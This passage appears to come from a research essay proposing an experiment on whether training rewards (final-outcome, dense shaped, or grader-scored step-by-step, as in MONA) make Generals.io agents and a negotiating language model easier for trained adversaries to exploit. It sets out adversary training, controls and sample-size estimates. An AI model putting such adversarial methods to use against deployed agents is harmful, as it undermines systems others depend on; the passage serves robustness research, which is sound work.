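A proper test would train the same model on the same task with the same amount of computation, and change only the reward. Generals.io would be a good place to start, because Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. A second test could use a language model that negotiates contracts:

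| Reward | Generals.io | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Final | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Value of the signed contract minus the value of walking away; 0 for no deal |
| Dense | The same, plus changes in the lead in land, soldiers and castles | The same, plus changes in the value of the best offer so far |
| Step-by-step | A grader's score for each move | A grader's score for each message |

The dense rewards should be potential-based, with a potential of zero at the end, so that they don't change the best policy. The grader should not see the outcome, and the agent should learn from each score separately, as in MONA. Any computation used for the grader should count towards the total.

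Researchers should compare agents trained with equal computation, but also versions of equal strength, saved at different points in training. The Generals.io agents trained with shaped rewards were stronger after a day of training, and a stronger agent may be harder to beat for that reason alone.

They should also run the whole experiment twice, once with each agent training by self-play and once with all agents facing the same opponents from the same starting positions. If the final-outcome agents were easier to exploit only in the self-play version, the reward would have made them so by narrowing their experience in training.

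The researchers would then freeze every agent and train new adversaries against it, with the same training budget each time. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) reports that, in a shortened version of the video game Atari Boxing, an attacker rewarded for every hit learned better than one rewarded only for the result. The researchers should therefore try both kinds of reward against every victim and keep the best attack. In the negotiation, they should reward the adversary for its own gains, since it could otherwise hurt the victim just by refusing every deal.

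Each adversary should also play other opponents to test for non-transitivity. Finally, the researchers should find the victim's decisive mistakes and record how soon each one led to the loss, because the original suspicion was about near-term play.

These results would count for or against the reward as a cause:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Final-outcome agents lose more often to weak adversaries, at equal strength and with shared opponents | The reward itself is a cause |
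| The difference appears only in self-play | The reward matters because it narrows experience |
| The difference disappears at equal strength | The dense reward only speeds up learning |
| All three groups are about equally exploitable | The cause lies elsewhere, such as in the network |
| Agents with dense or step-by-step rewards lose more often | Final outcomes are the safer reward for this task |

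The fourth result would mean little if the adversaries had failed against everyone, since the attacks might just have been too weak.

Agents trained on the same reward will also differ by chance. Suppose the adversaries' win rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across victims trained on the same reward. With four victims per reward, the difference between two group averages would have a standard error of about 11 points. With ten, the standard error would be about 7 points, small enough to detect a 20-point difference fairly reliably.

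The Generals.io experiment would need 60 victims, ten for each of the three rewards in each of the two versions. If each victim trained for one day on one GPU and faced six adversaries that each trained for a quarter of a day, the experiment would take about 150 GPU-days, not counting the grader. That is about a quarter of what Tseng and colleagues used to train their transformer for Go, although their processors were older.
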